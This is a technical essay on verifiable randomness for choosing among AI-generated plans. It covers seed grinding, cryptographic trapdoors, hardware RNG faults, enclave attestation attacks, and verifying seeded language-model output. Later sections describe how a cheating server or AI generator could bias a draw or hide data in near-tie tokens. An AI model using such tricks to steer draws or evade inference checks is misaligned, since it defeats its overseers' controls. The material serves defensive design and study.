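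If the contributions are combined with XOR, a last contributor who knows the other values can calculate the contribution that gives any chosen seed. Hashing the contributions together prevents this, but the last contributor can still grind, trying different values until one selects the plan they want. This takes only milliseconds when the list has 1,000 plans, so the order of contributions matters just as much with a hash as with XOR.

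Suppose the grid operator hashes NIST's noon pulse together with a drand value published at 11:59:57. A corrupt NIST employee would see drand's value three seconds before the pulse was due. At 1,000 signatures a second, they could try 3,000 versions of the pulse and have a 95% chance of selecting the harmful plan.

Using drand's value from 12:01 instead removes this opportunity, because the NIST pulse is already public by then. drand's members can't grind their value in response to the pulse, since each round has only one valid signature. If enough of them conspired, they could work out their value before noon, but they couldn't predict an honest NIST pulse. The draw is therefore fair if either source is honest, provided the candidate set closes before noon. It fails if drand's members pass their value to a corrupt NIST employee in time to grind the pulse.

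## Hidden trapdoors and unexplained constants

Even when no source of randomness in a draw is rigged, the software that processes the values relies on algorithms and fixed numbers that somebody chose. An interested party who supplied one of those numbers could have hidden an advantage in it.

The public number might have a trapdoor, which is secret knowledge that lets its holder predict or choose outputs that look random to everyone else. The designer creates the number and the secret together, for example by generating a VDF's modulus and keeping its factors. Or the number might be a ground constant, which has no secret key. Its designer tried many values and kept one with a hidden property, such as a weakness that other mathematicians haven't discovered. Anyone who finds that weakness can exploit it, whereas using a trapdoor requires the secret.

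### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four pseudorandom generators. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses the elliptic curve P-256 and two fixed, public points on it, P and Q. Its state is a secret 32-byte number s. Writing x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A, each step works as follows:

1. Replace s with x(sP).
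2. Using the new s, compute x(sQ), which is 32 bytes long.
3. Drop the first 2 bytes and output the other 30.

Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. If they can work out the point sQ from an output, they can multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. For example, if d = 5 and s = 7, the output comes from 7Q, and the attacker can compute 5 × 7Q = 35Q = 7P. The attacker can then compute every later output without learning s.

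To recover sQ from the output, the attacker tries all 2^16 values of the two missing bytes. About half of the resulting x-coordinates don't belong to any point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two points, but both lead to the same next state, so about 2^15 candidates remain. The attacker computes the next output for each candidate and compares it with the real output. A wrong candidate has a 1 in 2^240 chance of matching all 30 bytes.

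Anyone who chooses the points can know d by picking it first and calculating Q from P. Everyone else would need about 2^128 curve additions to find d. The designer could have ruled this out by hashing a public phrase to get Q, as a VRF does with its input, because then nobody would know d. The standard gave no such derivation for its Q.

In *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90*, Brown and Gjøsteen proved that the generator is secure if three problems are hard. One of them amounts here to telling whether two given points are the same multiple of P and of Q. Someone who knows d can do that with one multiplication, so the proof doesn't show that the generator is secure against them. Brown and Scott Vanstone also described the trapdoor in a patent application.

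The grid operator would be exposed if it used this generator for its salts. Each time it opens a commitment, it publishes a 32-byte salt containing one full output and two bytes of the next. That usually narrows the generator's state to one or two possibilities, so someone who knows d could compute the following day's salt and test guesses about secret plans. A beacon that published raw outputs would be worse, because that person could predict every later seed.

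### From a warning to a withdrawal

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, described the attack publicly in 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a back door. They suggested using different points and shorter outputs, but the standard fixed the output length and required its own P and Q in products that needed US government certification.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents about a $250 million-a-year NSA programme to make commercial encryption easier to break. The reports referred to a 2006 NIST standard without naming the generator. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) argued that the evidence pointing to Dual_EC_DRBG had become hard to ignore. NIST told people to stop using it and removed it from the final standard in 2015.

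In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on software that encrypts web connections. They replaced the standard points with their own, so that they knew d. On a cluster of four servers, the attack took at most 2.4 seconds against one version of a library from the security company RSA. Another version revealed only 28 bytes at a time and took about an hour, and Microsoft's software took between one and three hours. The certified version of OpenSSL resisted the attack only because a bug stopped it from running with Dual_EC_DRBG.

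These experiments prove that whoever made the standard's points could have used them to read encrypted traffic. They don't prove that the NSA kept d, and nobody has published a d for the standard's Q. The case that the trapdoor was deliberate rests on the leaked documents and on how few other reasons there were to use the generator. It was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives, yet RSA made it the default in its libraries, reportedly after a payment from the NSA. RSA's chairman said the choice had helped the company meet government certification requirements. Taken together, the circumstantial evidence against the NSA is strong, but the evidence that NIST knew is much weaker.

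### The point that changed at Juniper

Juniper Networks added Dual_EC_DRBG to the operating system of its NetScreen network devices in October 2008. Juniper used its own value for the constant Q, and later said that a second generator processed the output before anyone saw it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, examined dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. The two generators shared a counter, which Dual_EC_DRBG left at 32, and the second generator's loop ran only while the counter was below 32.

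The devices therefore sent out raw output. In the same release, the random values they sent unencrypted when setting up a connection grew from 20 bytes to 32. A practical attack needs at least about 26 bytes of this output.

In 2012 an intruder replaced Q in Juniper's source code with a different point and changed the expected answer in a self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Juniper distributed the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorized code. The researchers couldn't compute the intruder's d, so they bought a device, installed their own Q and decrypted its connections.

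No statistical test could have revealed the change, because the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d. Comparing the software on a device with the official release would have exposed Eddie Tipton's altered lottery file, but it would have missed this change because the official release itself contained the new point. An outside tester who had kept the self-test's original answer could have detected the change.

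Juniper's first repair restored the original Q, and the company committed to removing the generator only after further publicity. It declined to explain how it had produced that Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had the matching d between 2008 and 2012.

### Searching for a weak curve

An elliptic curve such as P-256 consists of the solutions to

y² = x³ − 3x + b

modulo a prime p, together with one extra point. Its designer chooses b, and some choices are bad. As *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* explains, mathematicians discovered in the 1990s that certain curves are much easier to break than others. The worst are those with exactly p points. Standards now exclude the known weak classes, but a designer who secretly knew of another could choose a curve from it.

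The banking standard ANSI X9.62 was meant to prevent this by having designers publish a 160-bit seed, hash it with SHA-1 and derive b from the result. People called such curves "verifiably random". Anyone can verify that b came from the seed, but not that the designer tried only one seed. If one acceptable curve in a million has a secret weakness, a designer who generates a million acceptable curves will probably find a weak one.

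In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) carried out such searches, using harmless features of a curve as stand-ins for a secret weakness. Their paper is a satirical guide for saboteurs, better known as the BADA55 paper after its example curves. They didn't claim that anyone had sabotaged an existing standard.

Bernstein and colleagues also examined a supposedly safer method, which replaces the arbitrary seed with a familiar mathematical constant. The hash function MD5 uses sines, SHA-1 uses square roots, and the Brainpool family of curves uses e. The public accepted all of these without complaint and would presumably accept cos(1) too, which one BADA55 curve uses. The researchers considered only 17 constants and their reciprocals, which gives 34 choices, or about 5 bits. They could still generate millions of curves by varying other details of the Brainpool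 procedure in plausible ways. A designer with that much freedom could target a one-in-a-million weakness and still give an innocent-sounding reason for every step.

### Where the NIST seeds came from

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that in 2000 NIST adopted curves whose seeds the NSA had supplied without explanation. The best-known story about the seeds' origin was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but searches for the phrase failed.

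In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator available to programs written in C, which someone had started from the computer's clock. It has a 48-bit state X and updates it by the rule

next X = (25,214,903,917 × X + 11) mod 2^48.

Owen (2026) reports in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that Claude guessed the NSA's program had used a standard random number generator from the 1990s. Claude noticed that some seeds had a 0 at the start of every 32-bit block, which fits lrand48, a function in the same family that returns 31-bit numbers. It then recovered the generator's state from the seeds and, because the generator's rule runs backwards as easily as forwards, worked back to the starting values.

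For P-256, the starting value was 871696354. Read as seconds since the start of 1970, this is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and tested the resulting curve, and the published seed was candidate 1,842. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this by rewriting the procedure and running it, as described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Six starting times between May 1997 and April 1998 account for ten published seeds, five of them NIST's.

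The match can't be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and with 8,192 candidates from each second, the procedure could produce at most about 2^39 seeds. A random 160-bit value would be among them with probability 2^−121.

### How much freedom the NSA had

The explanation makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves few seeds to choose from. Valsorda describes a 2017 technique that would have used 70 bits of freedom to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Someone who could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, would have had just under 30 bits.

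Thirty bits would still be enough to find a curve with a weakness shared by one suitable curve in a billion. But only about one candidate in 1,000 gave a suitable curve in these runs, so the search would have required testing about a trillion candidates on 1997 computers. Researchers would also have had to miss the weakness ever since. The small number of values a clock can supply would make a secret key easy to guess, but it is reassuring for a public constant because it limits the designer's choices.

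Why the program skipped some suitable curves remains unexplained. Valsorda worked out that it rejected any curve whose number of points took more bits than p. With that rule included, 21 candidates in the six runs were suitable, but the standards used only ten. Candidate 876 would have worked for P-256, and the program passed over three suitable candidates before the one it used for P-224. Valsorda suggests that the testing code may have used up some of the generator's numbers, or that a bug rejected good curves about half the time, but neither explanation fits well.

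Even if someone skipped those candidates on purpose, they gained only 1 bit of influence for P-256 and 2 bits for P-224. So little influence would help only if a large share of all curves were secretly weak.

Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, lists other values that remain unexplained, including the seed of one lesser-used curve and the standard starting points on four of the NIST curves. The discovery also doesn't rule out a trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. That generator runs on P-256, but its trapdoor would be in the point Q, which nobody has explained.

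### Counting the free choices

The same test works for any constant. List the values its designer could have used without having to explain them, and express their number in bits:

| Constant | Free choice |
|---|---|
| Q in Dual_EC_DRBG | About 256 bits |
| A NIST curve seed, before October 2026 | 160 bits |
| The same seed, given the clock explanation | At most about 30 bits |
| A curve made by a Brainpool-style procedure | At least about 20 bits |

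The last two figures depend on judgement. Valsorda deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the suspicion, while Bernstein and colleagues counted only variations they thought the public would accept. A follow-up to their work produced nearly two million plausible constants.

For an AI selection procedure, the count should cover every detail of the specification that could reasonably have been different, such as the hash function, the order of its inputs and any fixed text. The operator has to settle these details before the random value appears, but even that isn't enough if the random source has too few possible values.

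Suppose the grid operator chooses among 1,000 plans by hashing a four-digit lottery result with a fixed label. A designer who tries a million labels can typically find one that makes position 417 win on about 28 of the 10,000 possible results, instead of the usual 10. The search takes ten billion hashes, which is just under three hours on one core. Position 417 then has a 0.28% chance instead of 0.1% in every future draw, even though each lottery is fair and the label never changes.

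A 256-bit beacon value makes this search infeasible. The operator should also use the procedure's name as the label, instead of an unexplained string, and use standard algorithms without modifying them. If the procedure needs a constant with no natural value, the operator can derive one from a public random value that appears after the rest of the specification is final, as Tezos does for its delay function. These rules matter most if the generator helped write the selection software, because the generator may have chosen any unexplained number in the code.

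## Hardware entropy and attested enclaves

NIST's beacon, the salts in a commitment and the secret key of a VRF all start from random bits made by hardware. The grid operator could also run the entire draw on one computer, inside a protected area of the processor called an enclave. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program that ran there. Outsiders would then have to trust the processor's random bits and know what its signature does and doesn't prove.

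### From noise to a processor instruction

NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, better known as SP 800-90B, describes a hardware source as a noise source with health tests and an optional conditioning step. In Intel's published design, a random bit goes through five stages:

1. Noise: two inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, feed each other. The pair can settle into either of two states. It starts out balanced between them, and tiny random fluctuations in the circuit tip it one way.
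2. Digitization: the circuit records one state as 0 and the other as 1.
3. Health tests: a monitor checks the raw bits for signs that the noise has failed.
4. Conditioning: an algorithm based on the AES cipher compresses many raw bits into fewer, more uniform ones. If each raw bit adds half a bit of min-entropy, 512 of them contain 256 bits, which is ample for a 128-bit value.
5. Expansion: a pseudorandom generator, also based on AES, produces up to 512 outputs of 128 bits from each conditioned seed.

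Programs can get random values with two instructions. RDSEED returns conditioned noise, and RDRAND returns the output of the pseudorandom generator. Each also sets a flag to 1 if it succeeded or 0 if no value was ready. Programs have to check the flag because noise accumulates slowly. In a stress test of AMD's Zen 5 chips, Price (2025), in *[PATCH] x86/amd*, found that RDSEED succeeded on only 3.48% of requests from a single core, while RDRAND succeeded on almost all of them.

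### What SP 800-90B can establish

A developer who wants a noise source validated gives an accredited laboratory at least a million raw samples. The test data also include 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts, because a source can look random during any one run and still begin the same way every time.

The laboratory applies ten estimators of min-entropy and uses the lowest result, unless the samples appear independent and identically distributed. Aslan, Doğanaksoy and colleagues (2025) tested all ten on simulated data in *Observations on NIST SP 800-90B entropy estimators*. When each bit had a 70% chance of being 0, the true min-entropy was about 0.51 per bit. Two estimators gave about 0.77, but the lowest estimate was 0.32. When each bit had a 70% chance of matching the previous one, the lowest estimate was 0.05, against a true value of about 0.52. Using the lowest estimate therefore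 tends to understate the entropy of an honest source, which is safer than overstating it.

The estimators can't detect a dishonest source. Aslan and colleagues used AES output as a stand-in for perfect randomness, and the average estimates ranged from 0.85 to almost 1. But anyone with the AES key can compute every bit of that output, so for them its min-entropy is zero. NIST acknowledges that its testing assumes developers make a good-faith effort. Hall and Celi, who review submissions at NIST, require developers to justify their entropy claims by analysing the noise source instead of relying on the estimators. This helps catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could submit a convincing analysis and build something else.

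Health tests check for failures while the device is in use. One standard test raises an alarm if the same value comes up too many times in a row, and another does so if one value is too common within a fixed number of samples. A broken source that produced 0, 1, 0, 1 forever would pass both, so developers also need tests for the likely faults of their own design. Hill (2024), in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, warns that the standard's procedure for setting alarm thresholds makes both tests weak for most designs. Developers may choose stricter thresholds.

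In September 2025, NIST finalized SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), the last document in its series. It specifies four ways to combine noise sources with pseudorandom generators. The simplest design has no noise source and gets its seed from another device, while the most demanding uses fresh noise for every output. NIST plans to revise SP 800-90A, which once contained Dual_EC_DRBG, to make it consistent with SP 800-90C. The current version of SP 800-90B dates from 2018.

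### Processors that returned constants

Leung (2014) reported in *rdrand instruction fails after resume on AMD family 22 CPU* that RDRAND stopped working when a computer woke from suspension. Secure connections failed, and the encryption library OpenSSL stopped trying to generate a key after "too many iterations". OpenSSL's developers avoided these failures by no longer using the instruction, but this did not fix the underlying fault.

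The fault caused trouble again in 2019, when a newer version of systemd, the software that starts services on many Linux computers, failed on the same chips. LinuxReviews' *RDRAND stops returning random values on older AMD CPUs after suspend* reports that RDRAND returned 64 ones in binary every time while still signaling success. In August 2019, almost five years after Leung's report, an AMD engineer's patch hid RDRAND from software on two families of processors. In the patch, reproduced in greg k-h's *FAILED* (2019), the engineer attributes the fault to the computers' start-up software not restoring RDRAND properly, whereas LinuxReviews calls it a hardware bug.

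Leung noticed the fault because OpenSSL couldn't make a key, but a draw would have appeared to work. Read as a binary number, 64 ones equal 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, which leaves a remainder of 615 when divided by 1,000. If the grid operator used this value directly, plan 615 would win every day, and a plan generator that detected the pattern could put its harmful plan in that position.

Other AMD chips had similar faults. Launchpad's *AMD Ryzen 3000 series fails to boot* describes computers that couldn't start because of faulty RDRAND values. Paulyshka (2025), in *[PATCH 0/2] x86/rdrand*, tested at least three samples of another chip and found that RDSEED apparently returned all ones on every read, again marked as a success. The fix for the Ryzen computers made systemd ignore two known bad values and use another source. A sound 64-bit generator would produce one of those values only about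 once in 2^63 reads, so the check almost never rejects good output, but it catches only the constants it was written to exclude.

The RDSEED defect of 2025 was harder to notice because it was intermittent. Price found that Zen 5 chips under heavy load could return a zero marked as a success more than 10% of the time. AMD (2025) confirmed that the defect affects the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. It advised programmers to use the 64-bit form, hide RDSEED from software, or treat every zero as a failure. It scheduled fixes for October to December 2025.

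Suppose the grid operator picks a plan by dividing a 32-bit RDSEED value by 1,000, and one value in ten is a false zero. Position 0 then wins with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009,

or about 10%, which is 100 times its fair chance. Hashing eight values together would be much safer, since all eight would be false zeros only once in 100 million draws if the failures were independent. They may not be, because they occurred under load. AMD says a local attacker could influence the values, and an AI generator on the same computer might be able to create the load itself.

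Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's random number generator, replied to Price that Linux itself was probably safe. Even if RDSEED were its only source, the generator would start with 768 bits from it. About 688 of those bits would still be random, and the generator needs only 256. Donenfeld recommended that programs request random numbers from Linux instead of using RDSEED directly.

Donenfeld also pointed out that a similar fault in RDRAND would probably go unnoticed, because its pseudorandom generator would make the output look random even if part of its key were fixed zeros. An AMD engineer quoted by Snowhill (2025), in *[PATCH v2] x86/amd* said that, as far as he knew, the defect didn't affect RDRAND.

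### A chip that passes its tests

In 2013, researchers showed how someone could exploit this masking. Chipmakers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how each part of a transistor conducts. Working from Intel's published design, the researchers showed that changing only the dopants in some transistors could fix most of the pseudorandom generator's internal state, so that each 128-bit output depended on only 32 random bits. Anyone who knew the fixed values could list all 4.3 billion possible outputs. The output looked random to everyone else and passed NIST's statistical tests. The altered design could also pass the chip's built-in self-test.

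Even this chip would give each plan almost exactly a 0.1% chance in a single draw among 1,000 plans, since 32 random bits are more than the draw needs. The danger is greater for values that must stay secret. If the operator used one output as a salt, someone who knew the fixed values could check a guess about a secret plan against every possible salt in about 72 minutes, at a million hashes a second. A published output could also reveal the generator's state, and therefore its next outputs, until fresh noise arrived.

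Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, used an electron microscope to distinguish all the relevant types of doping on a test chip. This disproved the earlier researchers' belief that microscope inspection wouldn't reveal the change. The inspection needs up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a metal layer. It also requires stripping the chip down, so an auditor could inspect samples from the same batch but not the chip that will make the draw.

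### How remote attestation works

Even with a sound noise source, outsiders can't see what the operator's software does with the random bits. Remote attestation gives them evidence of which program used them. For the grid draw, it could work as follows:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code and exact instructions for compiling it, so anyone can compute the measurement, a hash of the compiled program.
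2. The processor loads the program into an enclave, which the rest of the computer's software isn't supposed to be able to read or change. It computes the measurement as it does so.
3. After the candidate set closes, the grid's regulator sends a fresh random number, called the challenge.
4. The program gets a seed from the hardware generator and draws a plan. It then hashes together the challenge, the commitment to the candidate set, the seed and the winning position, and puts the hash in the part of the attestation report reserved for the program's own data.
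5. The processor signs the report, which contains the measurement and this hash. The manufacturer has certified the signing key.
6. The operator publishes the report and the values in the hash. Anyone can check the signature, compare the measurement with their own and recompute the hash.

Without the winning position in the hash, the operator could attach a valid report to any result. Without the challenge, it could reuse an old report, and without the commitment, it could swap the list of plans.

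If the processor is secure, a valid report shows that the published program produced this result after the regulator sent the challenge. Checking such a report would have exposed Eddie Tipton's altered lottery file, because its measurement would not have matched the published program's. It wouldn't have helped with the 2011 visa draw, because the official program was faulty.

The report also doesn't show that the noise source was sound. On an affected Zen 5 chip, a program could pick position 0 because of a false zero and still get a valid report. Reports include version numbers for the processor's internal software, so the regulator can reject a version with a known defect if the fix changed the number, but it can't do this for a defect that nobody has found.

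### One published draw out of 1,000

Suppose the operator runs the honest program 1,000 times with the same challenge, gets 1,000 correctly signed reports, publishes the one it likes best, and deletes the others. This gives it the same 63% chance of getting a single harmful plan as trying 1,000 seeds in private, so attestation hasn't reduced its influence.

The challenge proves that the draw is recent, but not that it is the only one. A short deadline limits how many draws one computer can make. If each draw takes two seconds and the regulator allows ten seconds, one computer can make five draws, but 200 computers can make 1,000.

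The program can't solve this by remembering earlier runs, because restarting it clears the enclave's memory. It could save an encrypted record to disk, but the operator controls the disk and can restore an older copy before each run.

### Counters, registration and beacons

A hardware counter that only goes up can reveal extra runs. The program raises the counter by one before each draw and includes the new number in its report. If yesterday's report was number 417 and today's is number 1,417, the operator has hidden 999 runs. The program has to raise the counter before it reveals the result, or the operator could look at the result and cut the power before the run was counted. The counter must also survive restarts, and the regulator must accept reports from only one named computer, since a second computer would have its own counter.

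A gap of one might come from an accidental crash or a discarded draw. The operator should use a conservative plan prepared in advance instead of drawing again, as with a late VRF output.

With prior registration, each copy of the program creates its own signing key when it starts, and the key never leaves the enclave. Before the regulator sends the challenge, the operator registers one copy's public key with independent servers, as in NoCherry. The program needs a challenge to make a draw and accepts only one challenge. The operator can still start 1,000 copies, but only the registered copy's draw counts, and stopping that copy destroys its key. The operator can also see the result and refuse to publish it, so this method also depends on the rules for a missing result.

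Another remedy is to mix the enclave's random value E with a later value R from a public beacon:

seed = Hash(E ‖ R).

The operator has to register a commitment to E before R exists. It then can't tell which E will select the plan it wants, so running the program many times beforehand is useless.

The operator could also leave out E and compute the seed from R and the commitment to the candidate set, as in NoCherry. All 1,000 copies of the program then select the same plan, so the operator gains nothing by restarting it, and a faulty noise source in the computer does no harm. Including E, like adding a VRF, protects against people who can predict the beacon but lets the operator block the draw.

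### When the operator owns the machine

All remedies that rely on the enclave assume the operator can't read its memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads enclave secrets by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory connection. SecurityWeek reports that two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works against Intel's and AMD's latest enclave systems. It also defeats attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

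The manufacturers don't treat this as a flaw they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations.

That position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and trusts the data centre's guards. It is a serious problem for the grid draw, because the operator owns the machine and is the party outsiders suspect. Someone who extracts a signing key can forge a report for a draw that never took place, with any result and any counter value. Registering an enclave's key doesn't help if the operator can read that key too.

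The regulator could reduce the risk by keeping the computer in its own building, so that the operator would need help from the regulator's staff to cheat. If two computers with different owners each contributed a registered value to the seed, a cheat would have to break into both. But it is simpler to compute the seed only from the beacon value and the commitment. This method doesn't depend on the enclave, because anyone can recompute the winning position and reject a forged report that gives a different one.

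## Checking that the AI system used the seed it was given

When the seed picks an item from a list, computing the item's position takes one hash and a division, and every computer gets the same answer. The seed may instead control the AI system itself, as in Dalrymple's suggestion that certified randomness should determine the AI's behaviour. If a language model writes the grid plan and the seed determines its wording, checking the draw means rerunning the model with the same seed, which often produces different text.

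### How a seed affects every word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Many systems, including the widely used server software vLLM, then apply the Gumbel-max method. The software uses the seed to generate a random number g for each token and picks the token with the highest value of

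logit + T × g,

where the temperature T sets how much chance matters. The numbers g follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the probability that the model assigns to it.

Suppose T is 1 and three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1. If their random numbers are 0.3, 1.1 and −0.2, the totals are 2.3, 2.6 and −0.1, so the model picks the second token, adds it to the text and computes new logits for the next step. As *Break Step* (2026) explains, vLLM's random numbers for a seeded request depend only on the seed, the step and the token, so other people's requests don't affect them. But Prabhu and colleagues found that random number generators differ between machine-learning libraries, and even between types of hardware within one library. The same seed can therefore produce different numbers, so the operator has to name the exact generator too.

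### Why reruns differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Each logit depends on sums of thousands of numbers. The order in which a graphics processor adds them depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests are in the same batch.

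The resulting errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens nearly tie. But one changed token affects everything the model writes afterwards. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one large model on the same input gave 80 different answers, even though the model always took the token with the highest logit.

Developers can remove these differences by making the processor add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Vosti* (2026), several major systems now offer such a mode. *LLM-42* (2026) instead rechecks the tokens in a fixed way and goes back to correct any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) tested a third method and got identical tokens from three models whether each of 32 prompts ran alone or in a batch of 32, but no answer was longer than eight tokens.

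*EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 identical runs on two servers with the same type of chip. An older type gave slightly different logits, so an auditor who wants an exact match needs the same hardware. Commercial services may not offer exact reproducibility. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that the hosted models it tested accepted seeds but didn't reproduce their output token for token.

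### Comparing a claimed text with a seeded rerun

Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates rounding errors. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the whole claimed answer, then adds the random numbers from the declared seed to the logits at every position. The gap at each position is the highest total minus the claimed token's total, so it is zero when the claimed token has the highest total. In the example above, if the operator claimed the first token, the gap would be 0.3, far more than rounding normally causes. Because the logits are computed from the claimed text rather than from newly generated text, one changed token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

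In tests on three models, honest runs with vLLM matched the auditor's choice on at least 97% of tokens. Runs with the wrong seed still matched on 76% to 85%, because a model is often almost certain of the next token. The auditor therefore has to average the gaps over many tokens. The table shows how well this worked for the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the probability that a dishonest batch looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

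| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs varied across hardware set-ups. When the auditor used the same set-up as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

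A plan of several hundred tokens written with the wrong seed would almost certainly fail this check. A cheat could instead keep the right seed and change only tokens that nearly tie, where the gap is no larger than an honest rounding error. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated how much data a compromised server could hide this way. For a 30-billion-parameter model, their check left less than 0.5% of the outgoing data available for hidden messages, assuming trustworthy logs of every input, output and seed. At that rate, stealing a large model would take over 200 days instead of one. But a plan of 2,000 characters contains about 16,000 bits, and 0.5% of that is 80 bits. Choosing one plan from 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so a limit that is useful against theft could still leave a cheat with far more influence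 than it needs.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that exploited this kind of tolerance for small mismatches in a scheme for verifying how someone trained a model. It proposes assigning the random seeds in advance instead.

Like recomputing a position in a list, rerunning a model can't reveal how many seeds the operator tried.

### Proofs instead of reruns

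Reruns require a copy of the model, which many companies keep secret. With *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company instead proves how closely its answers to randomly chosen requests fit the model it claims to use.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, prove parts of the computation itself. They divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks, committed to the values passing between them, and proved the first and last chunks and three others picked at random. Running the model took much longer than making the proof, which took 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. If one of the other 161 chunks is false, the chance of picking it is only 3 in 161, or 1.9%.

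This check also needs a seed that the server can't manipulate. If the server's own commitment determines which chunks it must prove, the server can keep altering the commitment until the false chunk isn't selected. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend choosing the chunks with a value that appears after the commitment, such as a beacon round. Their system always takes the highest-scoring token, so it doesn't yet cover seeded sampling.

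### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use randomness to combine several models when nobody knows which of them are safe. The operator supplies k models, the number s of them it assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would produce that output.
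3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the sampler abstains.

With three models, two of them assumed safe, the sampler accepts a plan with probability equal to the average of the two smallest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all three. If they give an ordinary plan probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.009, the sampler accepts it with probability 0.0015/0.004, or 37.5%. If the third model always proposes a plan that burns out a transformer, each of the others might write that plan with probability one in a billion. The average of the two smallest is then one in a billion and the average of all three is about a third, so the sampler accepts the plan with a probability of about three in a billion.

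The bound on risk follows from multiplying the steps together. A round produces a given output with probability equal to the average over all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. If the safe models produce harmful outputs with average probability ε, each round therefore adds at most ε, and the total risk is at most

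Rε.

With ten rounds and ε at one in a billion, the bound is one in 100 million. Like the quantilizer's bound, it covers harms that nobody has thought of. Kalai (2025) acknowledges, in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, that the bound is useful only when ε is tiny. If safe models fail 5% of the time, multiplying that rate by ten leaves almost no guarantee.

Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Each round accepts something with probability Z, so the sampler abstains with probability

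(1 − Z)^R.

Z depends on how much the safe models' probabilities overlap. If Z is 0.1, the sampler abstains 35% of the time after ten rounds and just under 1% after 44. Two honest language models may almost never give similar probabilities to the same long text, and the sampler would then nearly always abstain. The sampler is better suited to short answers, such as the number of a plan on a fixed list.

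Kalai and colleagues tested the method with two ordinary image sources and a third whose pictures contained hidden credit card numbers. Over 30 prompts, the sampler never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four. This was only a basic check, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, and the third source assigned its own picture a probability of 1, which made it easy to reject.

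### Choosing the sampler's seed or running it again

The seed determines which model the sampler picks and whether the sampler accepts the output. If someone can try m seeds and keep the result they prefer, the bound rises to mRε.

In the transformer example, a cheater needs a seed that makes the procedure pick the third model in the first round and then accept its plan. About one seed in a billion works. The third model always proposes the same plan, so the cheater doesn't have to run any models during the search. At a million hashes a second, finding such a seed takes about 17 minutes on average.

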